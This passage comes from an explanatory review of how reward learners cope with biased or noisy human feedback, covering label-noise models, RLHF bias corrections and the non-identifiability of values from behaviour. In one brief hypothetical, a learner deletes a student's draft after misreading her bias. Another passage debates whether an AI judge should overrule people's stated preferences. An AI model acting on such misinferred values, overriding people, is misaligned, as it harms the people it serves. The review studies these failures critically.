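The choice of distance also matters when the learner has to infer only one number. Suppose it knows that the investment costs 90 and has to infer the return. If it assumes a discount rate of 0.90, it will infer a return of about 100.9 instead of 102. That 1% error is enough to make the investment seem worse than taking 1 unit now. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements between reward functions. They measured the distance between parameters because no guarantee about performance is possible without knowing where the program will be used.

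Hong and colleagues also assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best, and Skalse and Abate point out that this is rarely true. If both the cost and the return of the investment are unknown, the learner can't distinguish the investment from the voucher by watching someone with a discount rate of 0.90. Changing one into the other doesn't affect that person's behaviour, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. Strong log-concavity requires the likelihood to be curved in every direction, so it rules out the ambiguity that makes a wrong discount rate so harmful.

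Hong and colleagues' positive result is about averages, while Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible set of values. A single counterexample breaks this guarantee, even if the learner would do well for nearly everyone. They suggest relaxing the requirement to cover only a limited set of reward functions, such as simple ones. If an engineer is 95% sure that the true reward function belongs to that set, and the learner also chooses from it, then a guarantee for the set holds with 95% probability. Skalse and Abate note that a wrong discount rate can become harmless if only one step in the task carries a reward, but only because the discount rate then doesn't affect which policy is best.

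Hong and colleagues' optimism seems reasonable for a task with few unknowns, modest stakes and a person whose behaviour the model predicts well. It is much harder to justify for a learner that must infer many rewards at different times and then act on them in a new setting.

### Worst-case behaviour and worst-case data

The lever example is also a case of Huber contamination. The demonstrator's behaviour is a mixture of the assumed model and a distribution confined to the ten tiny intervals, with a contamination share of about 0.00001. Such a small share would normally do almost no harm, but here the learner goes wrong because all ten records happen to come from the contaminating distribution, an extreme version of the freak event that Bateni and Dalalyan warned about. Guarantees for methods that handle contaminated data usually hold only with high probability, so they exclude such unlikely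 records, much as Hong and colleagues exclude them by taking an average.

Skalse and Abate's worst case is different because it varies the person's values, and nobody tampers with the data. For some values, even a mild and perfectly consistent bias can matter a great deal. A contamination share is therefore a poor measure of such a bias. To account for the shift in choices caused by discounting at 0.89 instead of 0.90, a learner using Huber's mixture would need to allow for 0.6% bad records with the voucher and 35% with the investment.

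### Mismatched β and new environments

In November 2026, Villin and colleagues combined elements of both analyses. Like Skalse and Abate, they accept that behaviour in one environment leaves parts of the reward function undetermined. But they measure the curvature of the likelihood, as Hong and colleagues do, and use it to separate the parts that the data can determine from those it can't. Their learner watches the same demonstrator in several environments, because a change in the reward function that doesn't affect behaviour in one may affect it in another.

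Their bound on a mismatched β includes a small loss that rankings alone don't show. If the learner assumes β = 1 and the demonstrator's β is 10% lower, the learner still ranks A above B, but its choices are slightly too random and, by their measure, each loses about 0.001 units.

The same analysis covers any demonstrator whose behaviour fits a reward function close to the true one, including someone who has slightly misunderstood the task. The learned reward function then performs about as well as the demonstrator's own behaviour, apart from an error that shrinks with more data. However, the analysis requires a single distorted reward function that explains the behaviour in every environment. A short-sighted person's behaviour generally won't meet this condition, because the distortion depends on when the costs and benefits arrive. The same person would look nearly unbiased with the voucher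 and strongly averse to the investment.

Watching someone in several environments can still help a great deal when the error model is right. Villin and colleagues tested this with simulated demonstrators and gave the learner their β. After 100 demonstrations, they measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. When the learner could choose among ten training environments that all differed strongly, the loss was about 0.03, compared with 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment. When the ten differed less evenly, the loss was 0.13, compared with 0.24. Some loss can remain however many demonstrations the learner gets, because behaviour in a new environment may depend on rewards that had no effect in any of the old ones.

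## Error models that depend on the question or the person

Most of the learners described so far used a single β, flip rate or contamination share for every question and person. But some questions are harder than others, and some people are more careful. An error model can account for these differences without letting the data be arbitrary, either by limiting how much the error rate may vary or by estimating the rate from something the learner can observe.

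### A separate flip rate for every question

Under *Massart noise*, each question x has its own flip rate f(x), which can take any value up to a limit f_max below one half. The learner may know the limit but not the individual rates, so we can imagine that an adversary sets them. In *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, Diochnos (2026) considers this more realistic than a uniform rate because even experts find some items harder to label than others.

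Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, give an equivalent description in which an adversary gains control of each label with probability f_max and can flip it or leave it alone. This is Huber's mixture applied to each question separately, with a clean source that never errs and a contamination share of f_max. The adversary controls a random subset of the labels, whereas an attacker with a fixed number of flips can pick the most damaging ones.

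The learner can still recover the true order because the correct answer to every question is the more common one. With enough repeats, it could take a majority vote on each question. When questions don't repeat, it can look for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. For each question a wrong rule gets wrong, it has 1 − 2f(x) more expected disagreements than the true rule. This difference is always positive, so with enough data the true rule will have the fewest.

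However, when two rules are both wrong on some questions, the less accurate one may agree with the labels more often. Suppose one rule is wrong about 10% of questions, all with noise-free labels, and another is wrong about 30%, all with a flip rate of 45%. Compared with the correct rule, the first adds disagreements on 10% of the records and the second on only 3% on average, so the second looks better although it is wrong three times as often. This can't happen with a uniform flip rate, because every mistake then adds the same amount of disagreement on average.

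The guarantee also requires the questions to be genuine. Diochnos presents a proof, based on work by Kearns and Li, of what can happen if the adversary can rewrite the questions too. If 10% of questions concern one topic, the adversary can make right and wrong answers about that topic equally common by replacing 9.1% of all records.

### When fewer errors make the ranking worse

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an impractical amount of computing, so most learners minimise an easier loss, such as the Bradley-Terry loss. Minimising such a loss can fail under Massart noise.

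Suppose raters compare three answers to a medical question: an expert answer, a simple answer that leaves out something important, and nonsense. The expert answer is the best, but raters struggle to follow it and prefer it to each of the others only 55% of the time. They prefer the simple answer to nonsense 99% of the time. The error rates for the three comparisons are therefore 45%, 45% and 1%, all below one half.

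When every pair of answers is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their overall win rate. The simple answer wins 72% of its comparisons, the expert answer 55% and nonsense 23%. The learner therefore scores the simple answer about 0.5 units above the expert one, although most raters preferred the expert answer when they compared the two directly.

If raters had been wrong 45% of the time about every pair, the learner would have ranked all three correctly. It fails because they are better than that at recognising nonsense. *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin* (Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem. Massart noise can only lower error rates from a uniform f_max, which should make learning easier, but it breaks algorithms that rely on uniform error rates.

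Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos prove that the problem extends beyond Bradley-Terry to other learners that add up weighted features and minimise a single convex loss. For any such loss that falls as the fit improves, they construct data on which the learner does very badly, in some cases no better than a coin toss. Their algorithm instead fits a rule, keeps it only for the questions where it is most confident, and fits another rule to the rest. Its predictions disagree with at most slightly more than a share f_max of the labels. Chandrasekaran and colleagues achieve the same error bound with a single rule, and need about as much data as the best efficient methods for uniform noise.

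That guarantee is weak when only a few questions are very noisy. With f_max = 40%, the predictions may disagree with 40% of the labels even if the true rule would disagree with only 5%. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) gives strong evidence, based on a widely believed cryptographic assumption, that efficient algorithms can't do much better in general. The obstacle is computing time rather than the amount of data needed, which *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2020) describes as well understood.

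Predicting choices is also easier than recovering values. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that a model that predicts choices accurately under Massart noise may not have learned the weights behind them. If 55% of people choose A, they might prefer A only slightly, or they might strongly prefer it but find the question confusing.

### A bias that most people share

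Massart noise can include a bias, as long as the bias doesn't make the wrong answer more common than the right one. In the choice between A and B, present focus raised the error rate to 62%, which breaks the condition. The Linda problem breaks it too, since most students got it wrong.

Raising f_max above one half doesn't help. If 62% of people choose B, then either B is better and 38% are wrong, or A is better and 62% are wrong. If the error model allows both, we can't tell from the labels which is true.

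Even a small bias can violate the condition when raters are almost evenly split. If 51% of raters would otherwise prefer an accurate response to a comforting one, the 3-point shift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use as an illustration reduces that share to 48%.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

A learner can sometimes do better by estimating the flip rates. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, propose a version of DPO that estimates a flip probability for each comparison. They assume that the rater first forms a preference according to the Bradley-Terry model, and that something then flips the label with probability f. If the chatbot being trained gives the recorded preference a probability of p, the probability of seeing that label is

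(1 − f)p + f(1 − p)

This is the usual formula for flipped labels, except that f now varies. A small logistic regression predicts f from the lengths of the two answers, how predictable their wording is, and how much the chatbot's scores for them differ. Training alternates between updating this regression and updating the chatbot.

The correction changes how strongly each label pulls on the chatbot. In ordinary DPO the pull is proportional to 1 − p, so labels that the chatbot finds surprising have the most influence. Xu and colleagues multiply this by

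(1 − 2f)p / ((1 − 2f)p + f)

| Estimated chance that the label is wrong | Pull when p = 10% | Pull when p = 50% | Pull when p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | −0.07 | −0.30 | −0.21 |

A negative pull moves the chatbot towards the answer that the label rejected. The method can therefore handle flip rates above one half, which Massart noise excludes. Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, training on the flipped data leads to the same result as training on clean data if the estimates of f are right and none is exactly one half.

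The estimates are hard to get right because replacing f with 1 − f and p with 1 − p leaves the formula unchanged. The labels therefore fit equally well if the learner reverses its view of which answers are good and which labels are wrong. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimates of f converge if the chatbot's preferences are already correct. In practice, they train the flip model early, relying on neural networks to learn general patterns before they memorise errors. If most raters share a bias, the network may learn that bias as a general pattern.

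The flip model also can't represent some biases. It uses the average length of the two answers and how much their lengths differ, but not which answer is longer. So it can learn that raters make more mistakes when lengths differ, but not that those mistakes favour the longer answer.

In the main tests, Xu and colleagues flipped up to 40% of the labels in two datasets. With 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback flipped, a small chatbot trained with their method picked the preferred answer in 70.8% of clean test pairs, compared with 51.9% for ordinary DPO and 54.1% for the best alternative. With no added flips, their method scored 73.1% and ordinary DPO 68.2%. The chatbot's own answers improved less. At 40% flips, another AI model chose them over the starting model's answers 69.8% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best alternative.

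These flips were unusually easy to detect. A randomly chosen logistic model determined which labels were flipped, using the kinds of features described above, and the learner fitted a logistic model to the length features. Accuracy was slightly higher with 40% of labels flipped than with 10%, which suggests that the learner could identify most of the flipped labels. Human mistakes are unlikely to follow a formula that the learner can fit so easily.

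### Asking a judge whether an answer looks biased

Tiffany Horter and colleagues use outside knowledge about bias instead. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, an AI model acts as a judge and estimates the probability D that a rater's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. The learner then sets β for that label:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

The threshold θ is the value of D at which β falls to one half, and k sets how sharply it falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so β fell steeply, from 0.95 at D = 0.3 to 0.05 at D = 0.5.

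The score β depends on the answer as well as the question. A rater who says that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller gets a low β, while one who correctly says "bank teller" gets a β near 1. The correct answer is especially useful because the rater avoided a common mistake.

The larger experiment used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. Each question had a sound answer and a biased one. Horter and colleagues simulated biased raters by giving each question three labels favouring the biased answer and one favouring the sound answer. They trained a reward model on the labels, then used it to train a chatbot. The judge was a small language model that compared the two answers in both orders. They used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge's scores needed reversing.

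| Biased labels for each sound label | Correct answers, β fixed at 1 | Correct answers, varying β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before this training, the chatbot chose the sound answer 42.4% of the time.

The collapse to 1.8% happened because most of the labels were biased. With three biased labels for each sound one, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 scores the biased answer higher by the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1 units. Other fixed values of β did no better, because they can't reverse this preference. Further training then makes the chatbot choose the higher-scoring answer almost every time, so a 75% majority of the labels becomes about 98% of the chatbot's answers. With equal numbers of biased and sound labels, the reward model scores both answers about equally, and the chatbot does about as well as chance. Five biased labels for each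 sound one do no more harm than three, because three already form a majority.

The 1.8% is therefore weak evidence of how well a fixed β would work if biased labels were a minority, a case Horter and colleagues did not test. Counting majorities suggests it would work well.

When β varies between labels, a minority of them can outweigh the majority. If a question has three biased labels and one sound one, the sound answer scores higher if its label's β is more than three times that of each biased label. With five biased labels, its β must be more than five times as high, which helps explain why accuracy fell to 53.5%.

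This also explains why the judge must score the chosen answer. If the learner lowered β for every label on a question that tends to cause bias, the majority would stay the same. In a smaller experiment, Horter and colleagues made β depend only on the question. The chatbot was right 9.4% of the time, compared with 9.9% for a fixed β and 54.6% when β depended only on the chosen answer.

### What the judge can't detect

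The method works only for biases that the judge recognises. For the 21 types of bias on which the judge was more than 85% accurate, the chatbot improved by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four types on which it was less than 55% accurate, the gain was at most 1 point. When the judge misses a bias, most of the feedback still reflects that bias, so the chatbot learns it as before.

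Horter and colleagues also added noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. On average, the changes in β still helped more when the judge was right than they hurt when it was wrong. But the team calculated this without training new chatbots, and a small average advantage may not outweigh three biased labels.

The judge may account for nearly all of the result. It identified the more biased answer in 82.2% of validation pairs, so a program that always picked the other answer would have been right about 82% of the time. The trained chatbot scored 67.6% on the test questions. The experiment shows that a judge can stop a reward model from learning a bias, but it doesn't show that the raters' labels added anything to the judge's opinion. Real labels might add more, because raters know things about their own preferences that no judge can tell from the text.

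Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let an AI model overrule what people say they prefer. They reply that their method overrules people only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that they choose less rationally.

This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, where one answer breaks a rule of probability, but weaker when the supposed mistake might be a preference. Someone who takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow may be impatient, or may need the money tonight. If the judge labels every such choice as biased, β falls close to zero for all of them, and the learner infers everyone's preferences almost entirely from the few people who chose to wait. Asking raters to reconsider the flagged choices would at least leave the decision to them.

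### A reliability score for each person

Error rates also vary between people. In *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) give each paid worker a separate β between −1 and 1, where a negative value means the worker tends to pick the worse option. Their algorithm alternately estimates the workers' reliability and the rewards, and needs no questions with known answers.

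Shejole and colleagues tested their algorithm on about 250,000 judgements of which of two faces was older, from a dataset whose creators had already removed unreliable workers. It ordered 79.2% of pairs correctly, barely better than the 79.0% for a Bradley-Terry model that treated all workers alike. The difference grew when they added simulated workers who clicked at random, always chose the same side or reversed their answers. Their algorithm remained accurate when these made up to 44% of all workers, while the Bradley-Terry model became much less accurate.

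The algorithm judges workers largely by whether they agree with each other, so a shared bias looks like reliability. If seven of ten workers prefer longer answers regardless of quality, those seven will seem reliable and the three careful workers will seem unreliable. The careful workers may even get a negative β.

Some models give each rater a bias as well. BARP, described by Shejole and colleagues, adds a personal bonus or penalty to all the items in a group, such as immediate rewards, so it can show that one rater is more impatient than another. But adding 1 unit to every rater's bonus for immediate rewards and subtracting 1 unit from the value of each of those rewards leaves all the predictions unchanged. We can therefore learn from the choices how raters differ in impatience, but not how much impatience they share.

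### Mistakes that persist over time

The usual Boltzmann model treats each action as an independent draw, so it doesn't account for people's habits. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the person's values are already known, those four days don't change the model's prediction, which is still route B on the fifth day.

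Laidlaw and Dragan instead assume that the person draws a whole policy at random and keeps it:

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π))

J(π) is the total reward that policy π is expected to earn, with less weight on later rewards. The model assumes that each person draws one policy and keeps its quirks from one choice to the next, and that policies with higher J(π) are more likely to be drawn. If a person takes route A four times, Bayes' rule raises the probability of policies that take route A, so the model predicts that the person will take it again.

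Modelling a demonstrator as drawing a whole policy once, instead of making a separate noisy choice each time, could stop a learner from becoming too confident about what someone values. Suppose a demonstrator chooses B over A 1,000 times in a row, and the learner knows that one option is better by 1 unit but not which one. With β = 1, the usual Boltzmann model gives odds of about 10⁴³⁴ to 1 in favour of B. If the demonstrator instead drew one of two policies, always A or always B, and a policy's value J is its average reward per choice, the odds are only 2.7 to 1. If J were the total reward from all 1,000 choices, the odds would be as extreme as before, so β has to suit the way the learner measures a policy's value.

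A model in which each person's errors persist doesn't account for biases that people share. If ten people always choose B and the learner assumes that each drew a policy independently, the odds in favor of B rise to about 22,000 to 1, even if all ten choose it only because they are impatient.

Real tasks have infinitely many policies, so Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network to produce a varied set of good ones. The network receives the current situation and a list of random numbers that stays fixed, much as a person's habits do. They rewarded it for earning points and for behaving differently when the random numbers differed. They then trained another network on thousands of simulated games to predict a player's next action from the previous ones.

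They tested these predictions on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup. In all three kitchens, the usual Boltzmann model predicted people's actions no better than random guessing. The policy-based model predicted them nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other people in the same kitchens, although it was trained without any human games. It adapted to each player within a game lasting less than three minutes. When a player kept making the same poor move in the same situation, it began to predict that move, while the usual model kept predicting a better one.

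Laidlaw and Dragan also trained programs to cook alongside a simulated human partner. Programs trained with the policy-based model did better than those trained with the usual one. Surprisingly, letting a program remember its partner's earlier actions made little difference, perhaps because such programs are harder to train.

All these tests gave the model the players' goal, which was to deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan expect better predictions to lead to better estimates of people's values, but left testing this for future work. When the values are unknown, a learner could explain someone's daily choice of the same longer route by habit or by enjoyment of the walk. Both explanations predict the same route tomorrow.

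## Learning the bias itself, and what trusted answers add

A learner could try to estimate a person's mistakes and values together, to find out whether the person takes the long route from habit or for pleasure. Nobody would then have to guess the bias in advance. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that any reward function can produce any behaviour if it is paired with a suitable planner, so behaviour alone can't identify the pair that produced it. Every method for learning a bias therefore needs another assumption, or information from outside the behaviour.

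### Three explanations of one stop for donuts

Armstrong and Mindermann describe three explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly. Applied to Alice, who always stops at the donut shop, they look like this:

| Explanation | Reward for stopping | Reward for walking on | How Alice chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
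| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed rule, whatever the rewards |

All three predict that Alice will stop again tomorrow, but they imply different actions for a program meant to help her. The program should take her to the donut shop in the first case and steer her away in the second. In the third, it makes no difference which the program does.

A cautious program has this problem too. Suppose the value of each option lies between −1 and 1, so choosing wrongly between A and B loses at most 2 units. A program that tosses a coin loses 1 unit on average if one option is better by 2, and no other strategy has a smaller worst-case loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every program has some reward function that makes its loss at least half the largest possible, and the person's behaviour alone can't rule that function out.

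### Why the simplest explanation can be wrong

Scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it.

Any explanation that fits Alice's behaviour can be used to reproduce it, because applying the planner to the reward function gives her policy. The explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for that policy. Adding a few lines to that program would turn it into any of the three explanations in the table, so all three are about as simple as an explanation can be.

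A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it would need to include details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim about length as a conjecture, since nobody has a formal definition of a reasonable explanation.

Even if a learner found the realistic explanation of a person's behaviour, it could construct another by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. This second explanation predicts the same behaviour and is only slightly longer. Preferring simplicity is therefore not enough for the learner to determine whether the person is pursuing a goal imperfectly or avoiding it imperfectly.

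These results depend on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the right explanation is a single character, though they would already have to know that explanation. Requiring only the reward function to be simple doesn't help, since a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as possible. Requiring only the planner to be simple fails too, because always taking the highest or lowest immediate reward is a very simple rule.

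Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that learners need *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People seem to share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about each other's motives even though the same theorem applies to their inferences.

Knowing how someone reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who calls a bet. She might want the money and judge from the cards that she will win, or she might want to flatter her opponent and judge from his confidence that he will win. The two goals are opposites, but she calls either way. If we could see whether she relied on the cards or on his manner, we could tell which goal she had. With a real person, though, we would need to know what the processes in her brain represent.

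### Better predictions and worse values

Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He thinks working out what a person wants would still be an open problem even if we had unlimited computing power and a table of everything the person would do after any sequence of observations.

A perfectly accurate model of a person would reproduce the person's mistakes, so the usual engineering goal of more accurate predictions is not enough here. To do better than the person, a program also needs an error model that identifies which parts of the behaviour to discard. The learner that ignored present focus had this problem, since it predicted the demonstrator's choices perfectly and still provided the wrong option.

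Christiano accepts that a simple error model can be good enough for a narrow task such as driving, where people are close to rational. It is less likely to work for designing a city or running a company. He argues that the problem is hard, but leaves open whether a few modest assumptions would be enough in practice.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried two sets of assumptions. Both assumed that the demonstrator planned the same way in similar tasks. One set added that the learner knew the reward function in some of the tasks, and the other added that the demonstrator was close to rational.

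The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. Some demonstrators were rational, and others were short-sighted, discounted hyperbolically, or misjudged the risk of slipping. Each type came in versions with and without Boltzmann noise. A neural network served as the planner, turning a map and a reward function into a policy. Once the network had learned to imitate a demonstrator's planning, the learner could infer the rewards that best explained a new policy.

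When the learner knew some of the rewards, it trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards and inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. When it knew none of them, it first trained the network on simulated rational behaviour, then adjusted the network and the rewards together to fit 8,000 grids. Shah and colleagues scored each method by how much true reward a program could earn by acting on the inferred rewards.

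| How the learner modelled the demonstrator | Share of the maximum reward, average over all demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% |
| Assumed Boltzmann noise | 79.7% |
| Learned the planner, starting from rationality | 86.4% |
| Learned the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learned the planner and rewards together, with no such help | 2.6% |

The method in the last row fitted behaviour best. In new grids with the same rewards but different walls, it correctly predicted 72% of a rational demonstrator's moves, compared with 64% for the version that started from rationality. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless, which is the failure Christiano described. An engineer who chose between the two methods by their predictions would have picked the wrong one.

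Learning the planner helped most with demonstrators who discounted hyperbolically and also made random slips. For one type of these demonstrators, the learner given some known rewards earned 98.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 77.3% when it assumed Boltzmann noise.

But the neural network planned imprecisely. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed a rational demonstrator, the score for rational demonstrators rose from 86.9% to 98.1%. They conclude that this loss of precision far outweighs the benefit of learning the bias. Their results support this for demonstrators without random slips, where the exact calculation did better than both learned planners even when the demonstrators were biased. But with Boltzmann noise, the exact calculation's score for otherwise rational demonstrators fell to 8.7%.

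Mistakes about bias may also have mattered too little in these grids. A program could do well by finding the best square and staying there, and many biased demonstrators eventually led the learner to that square. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of consistent planning is also strong, because people may use different rules of thumb in different tasks.

### Inferring temptation from a route

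A learner can also start from a list of possible biases and work out which best explains the behaviour. Evans and colleagues did this for hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. Their model divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience.

Suppose k = 1, the donut is worth 5 and the café meal is worth 10. At the start of Alice's walk, the donut shop is three minutes away and the café is six. The donut seems worth 5/4 = 1.25 and the café meal 10/7 = 1.43, so Alice sets off for the café. When she reaches the donut shop, the donut seems worth 5 and the café meal only 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in.

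Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she doesn't foresee this change of mind. A *sophisticated* person with the same preferences foresees it and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model includes both types, along with people who don't discount at all, and uses Bayes' rule to estimate the person's type, impatience, beliefs, preferences and random noise together.

Alice's route can reveal more about what she wanted than her meal does. In the example, an identical donut shop stood closer to the start, so someone who only wanted a donut would probably have gone there. Alice walked past the turn to that shop, which suggests that she was heading for the café. The list of As and Bs contains no such clue, because it records only what the demonstrator chose.

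The route could still have other explanations, such as Alice not knowing that the closer shop was open. Evans and colleagues found that people given no background information explained her behaviour by false beliefs or a preference for the second shop more often than by temptation. People who had already seen her go to the café twice considered temptation the most plausible explanation.

In another test, someone ate donuts on two days out of three and took the long route to the café on the third. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% agreed, but the margin of error includes an even split. The result shows that people don't simply count meals, but it is weak evidence that they agree with the model. Human judgement was also the only standard of correctness, so the test measured whether the model shared people's normative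 assumptions.

This method assumes that the true explanation is on the list, instead of assuming one particular bias. If a bias is missing from the list, the learner can draw odd conclusions. Shah and colleagues describe a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner whose list includes impatience but not overoptimistic planning might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

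### Calibrating on questions with known answers

With known answers, the learner can measure a bias directly. If an experimenter knows that A is better by 1 unit, but the demonstrator's choices imply that A seems worse by 0.5, the delay must have taken 1.5 units off A's apparent value. Ghosal and colleagues used their calibration phase only to fit β, but the same kind of data can show which way to correct the choices.

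With only 100 calibration questions and 1,000 ordinary choices about a different pair of options, the learner can typically estimate the difference in value between those two options to within about 0.4 units. If the true difference is 1, that is enough to identify the better option. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the calibration, so more ordinary choices would hardly help.

If β is unknown, the learner needs calibration questions with at least two different known gaps in value. With only one gap, it can't separate β from the bias b, because the log odds are β(d − b), where d is the true gap. Knowing only which option is better is even less useful. With β = 1, the learner could conclude only that the bias is larger than 0.5 units.

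This approach assumes that the bias stays the same from one set of questions to the next, rather than assuming how large it is. A bias measured with a one-day delay may not apply to a one-year delay.

Difficult decisions can also reveal more about a person's preferences than easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions made without full information, where a person must trade off two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who thinks that missing an illness is nine times as bad as treating a healthy patient should treat whenever the chance of illness is above 10%. A learner can find this threshold from the doctor's decisions in uncertain cases, but learns almost nothing about it from near-certain ones. The paper proves that more uncertainty makes the tradeoff easier to infer, and can make exact inference possible even when the person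 doesn't decide optimally. However, a single tradeoff is much simpler than a full reward function, and the learner must still assume something about how the tradeoff affects decisions.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

Trusted answers are expensive, so engineers may have only a few of them and many biased ones. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, use the small sample to correct the large one. The idea is easiest to see with the share of As. Let T be the share in the trusted answers, F the share in biased answers to the same questions, and G the share in a much larger set of biased answers. The estimate is

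F + a(T − F) + b(G − F)

With a = 1 and b = 0, this equals T, so the learner uses only the trusted answers. With a = 0 and b = 1, it equals G, so the learner uses only the large biased set. With both at 1, the learner takes G and adds T − F, the error it measured on the small sample.

Earlier methods fixed a at 1, which removes the bias on average but leaves the estimate exposed to chance variation in the small sample. Frankel and colleagues allow a to be lower, which leaves a share 1 − a of the bias in place but reduces that variation. If the biased set is very large, the best value is

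a = B² / (B² + v/n)

where B is the bias, n is the number of trusted answers and v is the part of their variance that the biased answers can't explain.

Suppose the trusted source chooses A 73.1% of the time, and the biased answers don't help predict individual trusted ones.

| Bias | Trusted answers | Best a | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.4 points (present focus) | 50 | 0.97 | 1.1 points |
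| 3 points | 50 | 0.19 | 2.4 points |
| 3 points | 5,000 | 0.96 | 0.1 points |

Fifty trusted answers are enough to correct the large bias. They are too few to reliably distinguish a 3-point bias from chance, so the method leaves most of that bias uncorrected. This is a sensible way to minimise the average error, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculated that further training can amplify a shift of that size.

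In practice, Frankel and colleagues apply the formula to the adjustments a model makes during training, updating a and b along the way. In one test, they trained a reward model on about 80,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. It received human labels for 5% of the comparisons and labels from another AI model, the teacher, for the rest. Some teachers had systematic biases about length and formatting. The table shows the share of held-out human choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

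| Teacher's agreement with people | Human labels only | All labels pooled | Correction with a = 1 | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

ABC-Align did best with every teacher. The teacher in the last row agrees with people half the time, which is no better than a coin toss, yet using its labels improved accuracy by 5 points. Part of the advantage probably comes from some other effect on training, rather than from useful information in the labels.

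The method assumes that the trusted labels are right on average and cover the same mix of questions, instead of assuming that most labels are sound. Frankel and colleagues treat human labels as the truth. If everyone who provides those labels favours comforting answers, the correction moves the model towards that bias.

To correct for present focus, an engineer could ask the demonstrator to choose a month in advance, when both rewards are distant, and treat those choices as trusted. But this requires another normative assumption, that the demonstrator's earlier judgement is the better one, because the choices alone can't show that it is.

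### Treating every choice as the best one

In the economists' account, every choice is optimal and unobserved whims explain the variation, so there is no bias to learn. For choices made over time, the standard model that Rawat and Rust describe also assumes that today's whims affect tomorrow's only through things the analyst can observe.

Under these assumptions, the analyst can infer the differences in the options' total value, relative to the size of the whims, from the share of people who choose each option. To find the immediate reward, the analyst must subtract the value of what happens later. This requires knowing what people expect and how much they discount the future, and fixing the reward of one option as a reference point. Skalse and Abate showed that a small error in the discount rate can badly distort the inferred reward.

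In return, the model can predict behaviour under conditions that nobody has observed. Rawat and Rust describe a study that estimated what Danish car buyers value while Denmark had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. It predicted that lowering this tax and raising the tax on fuel would make most people better off, increase revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

Suppose, though, that buyers underestimate what they will spend on fuel. In the model, this mistake would look like indifference to fuel costs. The model might still predict fairly well which cars people will buy, but conclusions drawn from it about who would be better off could be wrong. Assuming optimal choice means choosing a planner that makes no mistakes, so any bias becomes part of the inferred values.

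### Limiting the cost of mistakes

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to learn from demonstrators who make mistakes, without assuming anything about how the mistakes arise. An engineer states how far each demonstrator's average reward may fall short of the best possible, and the learner keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits.

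Suppose A is better by 1 unit. An impatient demonstrator who chooses A 37.8% of the time loses about 0.62 units per choice on average, while a more patient one who chooses A 90% of the time loses 0.1 units. The engineer sets the limits slightly above the true losses.

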